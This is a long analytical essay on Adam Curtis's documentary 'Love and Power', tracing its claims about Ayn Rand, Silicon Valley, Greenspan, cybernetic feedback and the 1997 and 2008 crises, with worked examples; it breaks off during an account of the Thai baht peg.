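# Adam Curtis's "Love and Power": Ayn Rand, Silicon Valley and self-stabilising markets

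## The film, its title poem and its argument

"Love and Power" is the first episode of *All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace*, a three-part documentary series that Adam Curtis wrote and directed for the BBC. BBC Two broadcast the hour-long episode on 23 May 2011. In it Curtis argues that followers of the novelist Ayn Rand, in Silicon Valley and at the head of the US central bank, came to believe that computer networks would keep markets and societies stable without political control. He presents the Asian financial crisis of 1997 and the crash of 2008 as the failure of that belief.

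Curtis, born in Kent in 1955, has made documentaries for the BBC since the early 1980s, usually narrating footage from its archive himself. His earlier series include *The Century of the Self* (2002), on Freud's ideas and consumerism, and *The Power of Nightmares* (2004), on the politics of fear after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He told Film Comment, in a profile titled *All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace*, that he first meant to put Rand in *The Power of Nightmares*. He was studying the revival of conservatism from the late 1970s and doubted that it was a return to the free market. He called it "some weird technocracy", which helps to explain why a film about Rand spends so much time on computers.

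The other two episodes apply the same suspicion to biology. In *All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace*, Maria Popova (2012) writes that the second is about the idea that nature regulates itself like a machine, and the third about the idea that genes control human beings as software controls hardware. The BBC's *All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace* listing describes the first episode as a story of "two perfect worlds": the small group of disciples around Rand in the 1950s, and the global utopia that digital entrepreneurs set out to build in the 1990s. Love and power tear both worlds apart.

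### Cybernetics and feedback

The belief that Curtis attacks grew out of cybernetics, the study of how machines, organisms and organisations regulate themselves through feedback. Feedback is information about a system's output that returns to the system, as in a thermostat. The mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field in a 1948 book.

Suppose a homeowner sets the thermostat to 20 degrees and an open window cools the room to 16. The thermostat registers a gap of 4 degrees and turns the heating up. As the room warms, the gap shrinks and the heating eases off. If each adjustment halves the gap, it falls from 4 degrees to 2, 1, 0.5 and so on towards zero. This is negative feedback, in which the response counteracts the disturbance. Now suppose the thermostat is wired backwards, so that a cold reading turns the heating down. If each adjustment widens the gap by half, it grows from 4 degrees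 to 6, 9, 13.5 and so on. This is positive feedback, and a small disturbance grows until something breaks or runs out.

Both cases fit one rule. If *k* is the strength of the correction, then

next gap = (1 − *k*) × present gap.

With *k* at 0.5, the room settles at its target temperature, and with *k* at −0.5, the backwards thermostat, it moves further and further from the target. A third case matters for markets. When *k* is greater than 2, the correction is in the right direction but too strong. At 2.5, a room 4 degrees too cold becomes 6 degrees too hot, then 9 degrees too cold. So feedback does not guarantee balance, and even negative feedback steadies a system only within limits.

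A self-stabilising system returns to balance after a disturbance without anyone directing it. In the trailer, which Rick Poynor transcribed for Design Observer's *A Dream World Made by Machines* (2011), Curtis describes a dream that systems in nature, society and capitalism "could stabilise themselves" through feedback. On this account, the people who believed in the dream mistook one half of cybernetics for the whole.

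### The argument in outline

Curtis tells his story with many digressions, but the argument runs in a fairly strict order:

1. **Rand's ideas reach Silicon Valley and Alan Greenspan.** Rand called her philosophy Objectivism. It holds that reason is the only guide to knowledge, rational self-interest the moral aim of life, and unregulated capitalism the only just social system. Greenspan, later chairman of the US Federal Reserve, belonged to her circle in New York. In the 1990s many Californian entrepreneurs saw themselves as heroes from her novels.
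2. **Both come to trust computer networks to create order without politics.** The entrepreneurs believed that people linked by computers would form an order of their own, each following his or her own desires. Greenspan became convinced that computers were making capitalism stable.
3. **Bill Clinton leaves the economy to the markets.** Clinton arrived in office wanting expensive social reforms. Greenspan told him that the deficit was already too large, and that if he cut spending, interest rates would fall and the markets would boom.
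4. **Asia collapses in 1997.** Foreign money had poured into the economies of East Asia, where a property bubble burst. International loans let foreign investors get their money out and left local taxpayers with the debts.
5. **Chinese money restores an appearance of stability.** To avoid a crisis of the same kind, China's leaders held down their exchange rate, sold cheap goods to America and used the proceeds to buy American bonds. Credit stayed cheap, and the long boom looked like proof that the new stability was real.
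6. **The crash of 2008 follows.** Lenders had made loans that borrowers could not repay, and a housing bubble burst in the West as one had in Asia.
7. **People feel like "helpless components" in a system.** The Californian Ideology, Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron's 1995 name for Silicon Valley's mix of counterculture, free-market economics and faith in technology, had promised to free individuals from political control. In the closing narration, which Popova transcribed, Curtis says that people now feel the opposite. They know that the idea of market stability has failed, he adds, and cannot imagine an alternative.

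The film presents the love of its title through two affairs. Rand's affair with a younger follower broke up her circle, and Clinton's affair with Monica Lewinsky distracted him while the Asian crisis unfolded. Lieven Van Speybroeck's *All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace*, a set of notes taken while watching the series, describes the Lewinsky scandal and the Asian crash as the two forces that nobody could control.

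The argument depends heavily on the link between its second step and its third. The opening steps concern what certain people believed and where they learned it, while most of what follows is economic history. The ideas explain the history only if Greenspan and Clinton acted as they did because they trusted markets and machines to find a balance. Other motives could have produced the same decisions. A president might cut a deficit because bond investors demanded it, and a treasury secretary might protect banks because he had worked in one, without either having a view on feedback.

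Curtis gave a broader version of his thesis on the day of the broadcast, in The Register's interview *Adam Curtis*. The interviewer had worked on the series as associate producer, so the questions were friendly. Curtis said he had long wanted to make a film about managerialism but found it impossible because nothing really happens with managers. He turned instead to the ideology behind it, in which people are nodes in a system and the manager's job is to keep the system stable. Since the 1990s he had kept meeting this idea in theories of the web and in talk about the global economy and nature, always with the suggestion that hierarchy had gone. He was suspicious because he "hadn't noticed power had disappeared" and, as far as he could see, it had become more concentrated.

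Curtis traced this idea of order, based on information flowing around systems, to information theory and what he "loosely" called cybernetics. He doesn't object to it as engineering, but he does object when technocrats, the powerful and the public adopt it as a model for society, because a systems model, he told The Register, cannot deal with power. He added that the naivety of such models helps powerful people extend their power.

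These are separate claims, and the first is easier to defend. A thermostat holds a room at the temperature its owner has chosen, but it cannot settle a disagreement between two people who want different temperatures or decide which of them may change the setting. Describing a society as a self-regulating system leaves the same questions open, because a society is always stable at some particular level, and some people do better at that level than others. Showing that this omission also served the powerful requires historical evidence of who used these ideas and what they gained. "Love and Power" has to supply that evidence for finance.

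### Brautigan's poem

Curtis took the series title from a poem by Richard Brautigan (1935–1984), a San Francisco writer best known for the novel *Trout Fishing in America*. Brautigan was poet in residence at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) from 17 to 26 January 1967, according to *All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace*, a page on the Brautigan archive American Dust. The Paris Review and Erik Davis (2026), in *Machines of Loving Grace*, say he wrote the poem during this stay. American Dust dates other poems in the same book to the residency but gives no date for this one. In one of those poems, dated 24 January, Brautigan complains that he is bored no matter how clever the people around him are.

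The Communication Company printed the poem in 1967 as a single mimeographed sheet with a hand-lettered title, and gave it away. The company was in practice a duplicating machine run by the Diggers, a group of anarchist street-theatre activists in the Haight-Ashbury district. In April it published a free stapled booklet of thirty-two Brautigan poems under the same title. The print run was 1,500 copies according to the booklet, but Claude Hayward, who co-founded the company, remembered 500. Brautigan let anyone reprint the poems in publications that were also free.

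Each of the poem's three short stanzas opens with the speaker saying what he likes to think of. The first describes a "cybernetic meadow" where mammals and computers live in harmony and program each other. The second describes a forest of pines and electronics, where deer walk past computers as if they were flowers. The third describes a "cybernetic ecology" in which people no longer have to work, have returned to nature and their fellow mammals, and are all watched over by machines. An impatient aside interrupts each stanza, as the speaker wants this future soon, then at once, and finally insists that "it has to be".

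Readers have never agreed on how seriously to take the poem. The circumstances of 1967 favour a sincere reading. American Dust quotes the historian Charles Perry, who counts the poem as a famous example of a vision then widespread in San Francisco, in which robots would do all the work. Hayward recalled that its benign machines suited his circle's optimism about computers. Davis adds that Brautigan was enthusiastic about some aspects of the hippie dream, and suggests that one of the loving machines was the duplicator that let the Diggers print the poem for free. The Indian poet Vijay Nambisan, writing in 2000, also read it as sincere. He found in it a harmony in which neither humans nor computers try to dominate, and thought it too innocent for anyone to write by then, because people had come to assume that being in a machine's care means being in its power.

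The case for irony starts from Brautigan's manner, which Davis describes as a playful naivety that more or less concealed satire, anger or despair. Davis thinks the question of how ironic the poem is may be its core feature. Robert Gangewere, who reprinted it in a 1972 anthology on the American environment, observed that American poets seldom show technology and nature in harmony. He wrote that a reader who detects irony can place the poem in the mainstream of verse against technology. The wording gives some support to that reading. People say "I like to think" about things they would prefer to be true, and "it has to be" can sound like conviction or like someone with few other hopes left. The poem also shifts from mammals and computers programming each other in the first stanza to machines alone doing the watching in the last. On balance, the evidence from the time suggests that the poem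 is hopeful, though Brautigan seldom expressed hope without some mockery.

Curtis needs the poem to be sincere. He plainly uses its title ironically, since Brautigan ends with people set free and Curtis ends with them trapped in a system, but the irony works only if Brautigan meant what he wrote. If Brautigan had been mocking the machine utopia in 1967, he would be an early critic of the belief the film attacks, not an example of it. The series does seem to present him as a believer. Van Speybroeck records the poem as a "crystallization" of two ideas, the natural ecosystem and the cybernetic theory of computers.

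That entry, however, falls under the second episode, where the poem comes after the hippie communes and the rise of the personal computer, in a recording of Brautigan reading it. Van Speybroeck's notes on "Love and Power" do not mention the poem. The first episode therefore carries the poem's title but apparently not the poem, which fits the episode less closely than the title suggests. Brautigan imagined a world without work and gave his book away, whereas Rand's heroes live by work and trade and regard living for others as a vice. In both visions nobody governs, and this is the part that interests Curtis.

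Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, borrowed part of the title for his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, leaving out the words about being watched over. The essay sets out how AI could improve the world if everything goes right, and suggests that AI might compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. Amodei wrote that he meant his predictions "earnestly and sincerely". As Davis pointed out in September 2026, he does not discuss the poem. It appears only as a link in the first footnote. Nor does Amodei share the belief that Curtis describes, at least about politics. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to advance democracy or peace by itself, says that people will have to fight for that outcome, and does not think governments should hand their economic policy to a machine.

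## From Ayn Rand's circle to Silicon Valley's networks

Ayn Rand, born Alisa Rosenbaum in St Petersburg in 1905, left Soviet Russia for the United States in 1926 and worked in Hollywood before *The Fountainhead* (1943) made her famous. Her last and longest novel, *Atlas Shrugged* (1957), contains the fullest statement of her philosophy, Objectivism, and its plot conveys much of that philosophy.

Kunde, in *The Best English-Language Fiction of the Twentieth Century*, describes the setting as an alternate America where collectivism and statism stifle innovation. Dagny Taggart runs a railway while her brother, its president, looks for favours in Washington. Hank Rearden has invented a metal stronger than steel, and officials try to discredit it before they force him to sign over the rights. The country's most capable people keep disappearing because they are on strike. Their leader, the engineer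 John Galt, walked out of a motor factory when its owners began to pay workers according to need. He has since persuaded industrialists, scientists and artists to stop working for a society that lives off them and calls them greedy. Without them the trains stop and the factories close. At the end the lights of New York go out, and the strikers prepare to return.

Rearden's metal and Galt's motor come from reasoning, which officials can interrupt but not command. The strikers swear never to live for another person's sake, nor to ask anyone to live for theirs. The second promise rules out fraud and plunder, and several of Rand's villains are businessmen who live on political favours. For people who keep the oath, trade is the only honest way to get anything from others.

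The strikers' hidden valley in Colorado is the part of *Atlas Shrugged* closest to Curtis's subject. It has no laws or formal organisation, only a retired judge to settle disputes, and nobody has needed him yet. The residents get on because they all reason alike, not because of feedback, and Rand held that the interests of rational people never conflict. In a self-stabilising system, the parts can be ignorant or mistaken because the system corrects their errors. Rand was also not an anarchist, and outside the valley she wanted a government limited to police, courts and an army.

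### The Collective

In the early 1950s a group of young admirers began spending Saturday evenings at Rand's apartment in Manhattan, reading *Atlas Shrugged* as she wrote it. The group centred on Nathaniel Branden, a psychology student who had sent her a fan letter, and Barbara Branden, whom he married in 1953. Most of the others were their relatives and friends, including Barbara's cousin Leonard Peikoff, later Rand's heir, and the painter Joan Mitchell. They called themselves the Collective as a joke, since they were all individualists.

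Alan Greenspan, then an economic consultant in his twenties, met Rand through Mitchell, to whom he was married for less than a year. Rand nicknamed him the Undertaker because of his dark suits. He was a logical positivist, who thought that only logic and observation could establish anything and that moral claims were not knowledge. Rand believed she could derive morality from facts. Branden argued with Greenspan for months, and Greenspan eventually became a thorough convert. In November 1957 he wrote to The New York Times to defend *Atlas Shrugged* against a hostile review, calling it "a celebration of life and happiness".

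In 1954, when Rand was 49 and Branden 24, they told their spouses they were in love and asked them to accept a secret affair. Barbara Branden and Rand's husband, Frank O'Connor, agreed. Rand presented the arrangement as rational. In her philosophy, love is a response to one's highest values in another person, so two people who embodied those values ought to love each other, and a spouse who objected was being irrational.

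Branden meanwhile built a business on Rand's ideas. According to *How Influential Is Atlas Shrugged?*, people in some 80 cities gathered each week to hear his and Rand's taped lectures. In 1964 he began another affair, with a younger woman, which he hid from Rand for four years. When Barbara told her in August 1968, Rand broke with both Brandens and denounced them in her magazine without mentioning that she and Nathaniel had been lovers. Greenspan signed a statement repudiating them. The lecture business closed, and the Collective broke up. Curtis leaves Rand alone in her apartment with Greenspan still visiting. This compresses the story a little, because O'Connor lived until 1979 and Peikoff remained close to her until she died.

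The film presents this circle as a first attempt at the society that Silicon Valley later wanted. The episode shows that a belief in reason can leave people badly prepared for conflict. If rational interests never clash, anyone who feels hurt must have made a mistake, and Barbara Branden could hardly refuse consent without failing as an Objectivist.

The Collective is a poor small-scale model of a self-organising network because it always had a leader. Rand decided what was rational, and the members depended on her approval. The group was more like the communes of the 1960s and 1970s that Curtis described to The Guardian (2011). In those communes, he said, strong personalities dominated weak ones, and the rules forbade organised opposition because that would have been politics.

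### Five thousand people play Pong

Curtis's picture of order without a leader comes from a 1991 computer graphics conference in Las Vegas. In *Audience Participation*, Loren Carpenter of the animation company Pixar invited those attending to "be a pixel" in an experiment nobody had tried before. Kevin Kelly, later executive editor of *Wired*, described the evening in *Out of Control* and put the crowd at just under 5,000.

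Each person held a wand, a paint stick with reflective material on it, red on one side and green on the other. Carpenter and Carpenter (1994), in *Alles Spiel*, explain that torches would have cost too much and that wiring every seat was not feasible. A video camera picked up the reflected colours, and Carpenter's software located each wand and registered which side was showing. A large screen displayed a map of the hall with each wand as a dot, so people could find their own dot and change its colour by turning the wand over.

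Then Carpenter loaded Pong, an early video game in which two bats knock a ball back and forth. He told the left half of the audience that it controlled the left bat and the right half that it controlled the right. The computer counted the colours on each side and moved that side's bat accordingly. In Kelly's account, red moved the bat up and green moved it down, but the Carpenters later described the reverse.

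Neither account gives the exact formula. In a version with coloured cards described in *Recreating a system of audience control using coloured paddles* (2018), the share of each colour set the speed of the bat. A rule of that kind, with red as up, is

speed = top speed × (red − green) / (red + green).

In an invented example, one team of 2,000 players controls a bat with a top speed of 40 units a second. The bat is at height 50 on a screen 100 units high, and the ball will arrive at height 62 in one second. If 1,300 players show red and 700 show green, the bat rises at 40 × 600 / 2,000 = 12 units a second and meets the ball.

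Nobody in the hall can work that out in time, so suppose everyone shows red. After half a second the bat has risen 20 units to 70, which is 8 too high. If 1,400 players now turn to green, the bat falls at 16 units a second and reaches 62 as the ball arrives. If all 2,000 turn, it drops to 50 and misses. The team does well because its members don't all react the same way. The Carpenters said that in the real game the bat went too far when a whole side showed one colour, so a few people had to show the other colour or lower their wands.

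Kelly says the crowd played reasonably well and kept up when Carpenter made the ball faster. They did much worse at Carpenter's next game, a flight simulator in which one half of the hall controlled roll and the other half pitch. The plane responded only after a long delay, so people shouted for more green and then for more red, and each correction overshot. They abandoned two landings, finished by rolling the plane through a full circle, and gave themselves a standing ovation. The players and wands had not changed, and Kelly, who admired the whole performance, blamed the delay. Many economic decisions take far longer to show their effects than a plane's controls do.

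Pong was also easy because everyone on a team had the same goal. The Carpenters recommended simple goals and few rules, and found that yes-or-no questions bored a crowd that did not care about the subject. People in a society often disagree about the goal itself, and averaging their votes does not settle the disagreement. Each wand also counted equally, whereas people with more money have more influence in a market.

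The crowd was also playing a game that somebody else had designed. Carpenter chose the game, changed the speed of the ball without warning and decided how votes became movement. In the 2018 version the bat was too slow, and the designer had to alter the code and reload the game, which the crowd could not have done by raising cards. The Carpenters reported that some people worried about the system being used to control an excited crowd. They thought this unlikely because the experience depended on personal choice, and added that they owned the patent.

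Curtis told The Guardian that Carpenter saw freedom with order in the game, while Curtis saw "disempowered slaves locked to a giant machine screen". He exaggerates, since the players were enjoying themselves and could put down their wands, but he has a point that they hadn't chosen the game. The newspaper's own description, in which hundreds of people were "told nothing", makes the event sound more mysterious than it was. Kelly's crowd was thousands of graphics experts who knew which bat they controlled and had probably all played Pong.

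The ideas in this scene conflict with those in the one before it. Kelly called his chapter "Hive Mind", whereas Rand's hero in *The Fountainhead* tells a jury that "there is no such thing as a collective brain". A strict Objectivist should have found Carpenter's experiment repellent, since it worked by averaging 5,000 individual judgements. The film links Rand to the network enthusiasts through their shared dislike of political authority.

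### The Californian Ideology and an early dissenter

In *The Californian Ideology*, published in the London magazine *Mute*, Barbrook and Cameron (1995) of the University of Westminster offered an explanation of how people could believe in both the collective and the heroic individual. On their account, the New Left's heirs expected computer networks to become an "electronic agora", where citizens would speak without censorship and share information as a gift. The New Right expected an electronic marketplace, where everyone could become an entrepreneur and the state would wither away. Barbrook and Cameron argued that people could hold both hopes because of technological determinism, the belief that machines shape society whatever people decide. If technology was going to free everyone anyway, people didn't need to argue about which kind of freedom it would bring.

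Barbrook and Cameron objected mainly on historical grounds. Public money had paid for much of early computing, and Californian electronics companies had relied on defence contracts for decades. When Japanese firms threatened the American microchip industry, libertarian entrepreneurs joined a state-sponsored cartel. The essay offered an alternative in Minitel, the French network that gained users when the nationalised telephone company gave away terminals.

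Curtis takes his vocabulary from the essay, but it offers little support for the role he assigns to Rand. The *Mute* text never mentions her. In its account, the ideology's patron saint is the media theorist Marshall McLuhan, and its rugged individualists come from the science fiction of Robert Heinlein and Isaac Asimov. The essay is also a polemic by outsiders. Barbrook told Schneider (2023), in *Polemic Becomes Canon*, that he and Cameron were too busy setting up a master's course to do their own research in the Bay Area, so they worked from books, magazines and the net. He thinks the ideology was aimed at well-paid designers and programmers, to bring them into line behind large companies. This claim is narrower than Curtis's, which covers a whole society.

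Carmen Hermosillo was a member of the WELL, a conferencing system in Sausalito, California, with roots in the hippie *Whole Earth Catalog*, where she posted as "humdog". In *pandora's vox* (1994) she argued that online communities turned their members' words into a commodity. Members wrote about their private lives, other members paid to read about them, and the company that owned the board kept the money. She had been paying two dollars an hour to produce the entertainment herself. "i sold my soul like a tennis shoe", she wrote, and the company's tape backups held everything she had said.

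Her two main examples concern power as much as money. In July 1993, members of the WELL destroyed a man's reputation because he had been involved with several women at once. In October 1994, a discussion of one family's troubles ran out of control for days. The first discussion ended up in an archive where few people would look, and someone deleted the second. These are one disillusioned member's stories, and they don't show that online life had to go this way. But they contradict the claim that hierarchy had disappeared, because whoever could delete a conversation had a power its participants lacked. Barbrook later told Schneider much the same thing, that the WELL operated like a collective but had an owner.

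### How much did Silicon Valley owe to Rand?

Admirers of Rand often say that *Atlas Shrugged* is the second most influential book in America after the Bible. *How Influential Is Atlas Shrugged?*, published on a libertarian site, traced the claim to a survey that the Book-of-the-Month Club and the Library of Congress's Center for the Book ran in 1991. The survey company wrote to 5,000 randomly chosen club subscribers, of whom 2,032 replied and 778 named at least one book that had influenced their lives.

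| | Number | Share of the 778 who named a book |
|---|---|---|
| Named the Bible | 166 | 21.3% |
| Named *Atlas Shrugged* | 17 | 2.2% |

*Atlas Shrugged* came second with only seventeen votes in a poll that asked book-club members which books had influenced their own lives. A few different replies could have changed the order of every book below the Bible. The poll did not measure Rand's influence on engineers or in California.

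Sales figures do not help much either. According to The Atlas Society, which promotes Rand's ideas, the novel sold an average of 74,000 copies a year in the 1980s, 95,300 in the 1990s, about 167,000 in the 2000s and 303,500 in the 2010s. It sold steadily in the decade when, on Curtis's account, Rand's ideas took hold in Silicon Valley, but it sold most after the crash.

Curtis's evidence is testimony, including reports of entrepreneurs who named companies or children after Rand or her characters. Times Higher Education's *TV review* repeats the claim about the children. The claim is believable, and choosing such a name is a stronger sign of devotion than owning her books. But nobody has compared the number of these entrepreneurs with the thousands who started companies and did not use such names. One of the film's witnesses, the software entrepreneur John McCaskey, had served on the board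 of the Ayn Rand Institute, so he knew the valley's Objectivists well and was hardly a typical founder. It is also hard to tell whether Rand influenced founders or flattered them, because a young man who already means to build a company will naturally enjoy a novel in which the world depends on people like him.

*From Counterculture to Cyberculture* (Turner, 2006) gives a better-documented history of the network ideal. Fred Turner, a Stanford historian, starts in the laboratories of the Second World War and the Cold War, where scientists from different fields worked together with little regard for rank and adopted cybernetics as a common language. Artists took it up too. In an extract on Resilience, Turner describes John Cage and Robert Rauschenberg reading Norbert Wiener and later McLuhan and the designer Buckminster Fuller. The ideas reached Stewart Brand through these artists and authors,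 and he started the *Whole Earth Catalog* for people setting up communes and later co-founded the WELL.

In the 2017 interview *Don't Be Evil*, Turner distinguishes two countercultures. The New Left went into politics to change it, while the communalists gave up on politics and put their hopes in tools and a change of consciousness. Turner traces Silicon Valley's faith in technology to the communalists. Their heirs could therefore believe in order without government even if they had never read Rand's novels.

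Turner also challenges the idea of the heroic founder. In an interview quoted by Technoccult (2014), he points out that the road trips of the 1960s depended on Eisenhower's highways, which never feature in the story because they are boring. He says the real heroes of technology likewise need "whole systems of support".

Curtis knew this history, since Turner appears in the second episode, which covers the communes. The first episode leaves most of it out and focuses on Rand instead. In *All watched over by Ayn Rand*, the architectural theorist Coyne observed that the digital age draws on many philosophies, and that some social media rhetoric is benignly collectivist and thus opposed to Rand. On the evidence, Rand gave some founders a flattering picture of themselves and a moral defence of getting rich, but their idea of a self-stabilising network probably came from elsewhere.

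### What Greenspan kept

Greenspan acknowledged Rand's influence himself. In a passage from his 2007 memoir, *The Age of Turbulence*, quoted by Bauman Rare Books, he named Rand and the economist Arthur Burns as the teachers who had the greatest impact on his life. He credited Rand with making him look beyond economics to how individuals and societies behave.

It is hard to say which of Rand's beliefs Alan Greenspan still held when he had power. In 1966 he published "Gold and Economic Freedom" in her magazine *The Objectivist*. Under a gold standard, he argued, banks can lend only in some proportion to the gold behind their deposits, which limits both credit booms and government borrowing. Without one, a government can pay for its deficits by letting money lose value, which quietly takes wealth from savers. He blamed the Federal Reserve for the Great Depression, arguing that the reserves it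 pumped into the banks in 1927 to help Britain keep its gold had spilled into the stock market and led to the crash.

Twenty-one years later he became chairman of the Federal Reserve and stayed until 2006, managing a currency not backed by gold. A strict reader of the essay would have to conclude that he was serving the side he had opposed in it. Rand died before his appointment, but she had attended his swearing-in as President Ford's chief economic adviser in 1974 and seems to have regarded him as an ally inside the government.

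Greenspan's own explanation in the memoir is that he had come to doubt parts of the system. Objectivists considered taxation immoral because it takes property by force. He asked how a government could then pay for the police who protect people's rights. Rand's answer was voluntary contributions, which he found inadequate because people might refuse. He decided to promote free markets from the inside and accepted that this would require compromise. He still found the case for unfettered competition compelling.

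So Greenspan gave up the gold standard and the objection to taxes, but kept a strong presumption that competing private firms would discipline one another better than officials could. This matters for the rest of Curtis's argument because it affects how a central banker treats banks. But the presumption did not include a theory of computers. Rand died in 1982, and her novels are about railways, steel and architecture. If Greenspan believed in the 1990s that information technology was making capitalism more stable, his reasons must have come from outside her circle.

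## Self-stabilising markets, from Clinton's New Economy to the crash of 2008

Greenspan met Bill Clinton in Little Rock in December 1992, a month after Clinton won the presidency on promises of new public spending. In Curtis's telling, Greenspan persuaded him to let the markets transform America, with computer networks supplying what Design Observer called "instantaneous feedback".

The advice itself was about bonds. The Fed controls short-term interest rates, which stood at 3%, but the government was paying about 7.4% to borrow for thirty years. Greenspan thought that lenders were charging extra because they expected large deficits to end in inflation. Roughly,

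long-term rate = expected average short-term rate + premium for risk.

A believable plan to cut the deficit would shrink the premium, making mortgages and company loans cheaper. Private spending would then make up for the public spending Clinton gave up.

Clinton's 1993 budget aimed to reduce deficits by about $500 billion over five years. Around half of that came from higher taxes, including a rise in the top rate of income tax from 31% to 39.6%, which ran against the politics of *Atlas Shrugged*. The thirty-year Treasury rate fell below 6% that autumn. It was back above 8% a year later, after the Fed started raising its own rate, which reached 6% by early 1995, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Guiding Monetary Policy during a Productivity Boom* (2026). The federal budget reached a surplus in 1998, helped by a boom in tax receipts.

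Clinton also had reasons to cut the deficit that had nothing to do with computers. A PBS documentary on the world economy described a dinner during the campaign at which he tried to convince Wall Street executives, who wanted lower deficits and free trade, that he shared their views. Another PBS programme reported that banks, brokerages and insurers gave his campaign $1.7 million. Robert Rubin, whose firm Goldman Sachs was the largest business contributor, became his senior economic adviser and in 1995 his Treasury secretary.

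### Computers and hedging

Computers enter the film's story through the banks, which used them to estimate risk and hedge it. According to The Arts Desk's *All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace, BBC Two*, the film claims that people shared a delusion that computers could smooth and manage currency movements.

Hedging means taking a second financial position that gains when the first one loses. Suppose a bank owns $100 million of shares and sells $80 million of futures, contracts that pay it when share prices fall. A 10% fall costs the bank $10 million on the shares and earns it $8 million on the futures, so it loses only $2 million. The buyer of the futures loses the other $8 million. Hedging moves risk to someone else, so it makes the whole system safer only if that person can bear the loss.

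To decide how much risk to keep, banks estimated how much they might lose on a bad day. If price changes follow a bell curve, the loss a bank should exceed on only one day in a hundred is

2.33 × typical daily change × size of holding.

With a typical change of 1% and a holding of $100 million, that is $2.33 million. If the bank sets this as its limit and the typical change doubles to 2%, it has to sell half its shares to get back under the limit. Selling makes a single bank safer. But when many banks with similar models sell together, they can create positive feedback in the market, in which prices swing more widely, the banks' estimates of risk rise again, and they have to sell more.

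Regulators saw something like this in September 1998, when Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with two Nobel laureates among its partners, nearly collapsed after Russia defaulted on its debt. The New York Fed brought together fourteen banks and securities firms, which put in $3.6 billion.

Curtis's account of the models is therefore well supported, but Greenspan did not believe that anyone could model the economy as a whole. In *The Challenge of Central Banking in a Democratic Society*, Greenspan (1996) said there was "no simple model of the American economy" able to explain output, employment and inflation. He added that a hugely complex set of equations might do it, but the Fed had not found one and he doubted that anyone else had.

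### The productivity puzzle of 1996

The New Economy was the 1990s belief that information technology had raised productivity (output per hour of work) and tamed the cycle of boom and bust. In 1996 the claim about productivity seemed to be failing, because profits were rising but measured productivity was not.

The two are hard to reconcile. A firm's labour cost per unit is hourly pay divided by output per hour, so it grows at about the rate of pay growth minus productivity growth. If pay rises by 3.5% and productivity by 0.5%, labour cost per unit rises by 3%. If prices rise by only 2%, profit margins should shrink. Since American margins were growing, either the boom was unreal or some of the measurements were wrong.

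In the film, Greenspan first warned of a bubble, backed down after a political outcry, and then talked himself into believing that the data had missed new kinds of productivity. The Fed's transcripts show a different order of events. Anderson and Kliesen (2010), in *FOMC Learning and Productivity Growth (1985-2003)*, followed the argument through the meetings of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets American interest rates. Greenspan was already telling the committee in December 1992 that better software was letting companies reorganise their work. In December 1995, a year before his famous warning about share prices, he said of the productivity figures that "the data are lousy", and offered his view as a hypothesis that nobody could confirm for five to ten years.

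Greenspan also had the figures checked. Two Fed economists, Carol Corrado and Larry Slifman, found no acceleration in the data, but they did find that the official numbers implied productivity in unincorporated service businesses had fallen by about half a percent a year for two decades. That was hard to believe when such firms were buying computers. The error probably lay in the price indices. If statisticians overstate how fast prices rise, they understate how much real output has grown. Greenspan raised this difficulty in the 1996 speech too, asking how anyone could compare the price of a cataract operation over ten years when the operation had changed so much.

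The St. Louis Fed sets the first published growth rates beside the later revisions:

| Productivity growth over the year to | First published | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 1995 | 3.4% | 1.6% |
| Third quarter of 1996 | 0.4% | 2.5% |

The first productivity figures showed a collapse, but the revised ones show an acceleration. *How Does the FOMC Learn About Economic Revolutions?* (Anderson and Kliesen, 2011) reports a consensus among economists that the productivity trend rose around 1995, so Greenspan was right on this point and the film is wrong. His view also affected interest rates. In 1996 a substantial minority of the FOMC wanted to raise them, but he persuaded the committee to hold them at 5.25%. Inflation stayed low as unemployment fell.

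A real improvement in productivity can still set off a bubble in share prices, as Greenspan knew. *Irrational exuberance* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites a 1959 issue of *Fortune* in which Greenspan, then 33 and a member of Rand's circle, explained that investors grow overconfident when excessive credit goes unpunished, which is a form of positive feedback. At the FOMC meeting of 24 September 1996 he acknowledged "a stock market bubble problem", according to a transcript quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (2002). He guaranteed that the Fed could get rid of the bubble by raising margin requirements, the share of the price that investors must pay with their own money, but worried about what else that might do.

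In public he was less direct, asking in his December speech how anyone could know when "irrational exuberance" had pushed asset prices too high. In February 1997 he told Congress that there was no evidence "that the business cycle has been repealed", according to the extract in NYU Stern's *Alan Greenspan’s Views on Risk Premiums*. The Fed raised its rate by a quarter of a point in March, but he never raised margin requirements, and technology shares rose for three more years before they crashed. Curtis would have had a stronger case if he had accused Greenspan of seeing the bubble and leaving it alone.

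Economists have returned to this episode because of AI. The St. Louis Fed suggests that policymakers may be able to learn from the 1990s if AI raises productivity. EconoTimes' *Fed Chair Warsh Says AI Could Boost US Economic Productivity* (2026) reports that Fed chairman Kevin Warsh expects productivity to improve significantly over the medium term. Alan Blinder, once Greenspan's deputy, told Roytburg (2026), in *The man who invented the Fed’s magic trick just died*, that he saw "eerie parallels" and hoped the current boom would end differently.

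### How the Asian crisis worked

Thailand's central bank pegged the baht to the dollar, promising to exchange the two at a nearly fixed rate of about 25 baht to the dollar. To keep the promise, it had to sell dollars from its reserves whenever too many people wanted to get rid of baht. While people believed the promise, Thai companies had a strong reason to borrow abroad, because interest rates on dollar loans were lower.

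A Thai firm that needs 25 million baht could borrow it locally at 13% and pay 3.25 million baht a year in interest. If it instead borrows $1 million at 8%, when a dollar is worth 25 baht, it pays $80,000, or 2 million baht, and saves 1.25 million a year. If the dollar then rises to 50 baht, the firm still owes $1 million, but that is now 50 million baht, and the annual interest has doubled to 4 million. The extra 25 million of debt equals twenty years of interest savings. If the firm owns 40 million baht of property and machines, its net worth falls from 15 million baht to minus 10 million, even if it has kept all its customers.

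The firm could have hedged by agreeing in advance to buy dollars at a set price, but that would have used up much of the saving, and the peg made it seem unnecessary. Many loans also fell due within a year, while the money had gone into office blocks that would take much longer to pay for themselves. When lenders stopped renewing loans, borrowers had to find dollars at once. Firms not yet asked for repayment also bought dollars to protect themselves. Each purchase pushed the baht lower and made the remaining dollar debts more expensive to repay, a positive feedback that drove further capital flight.

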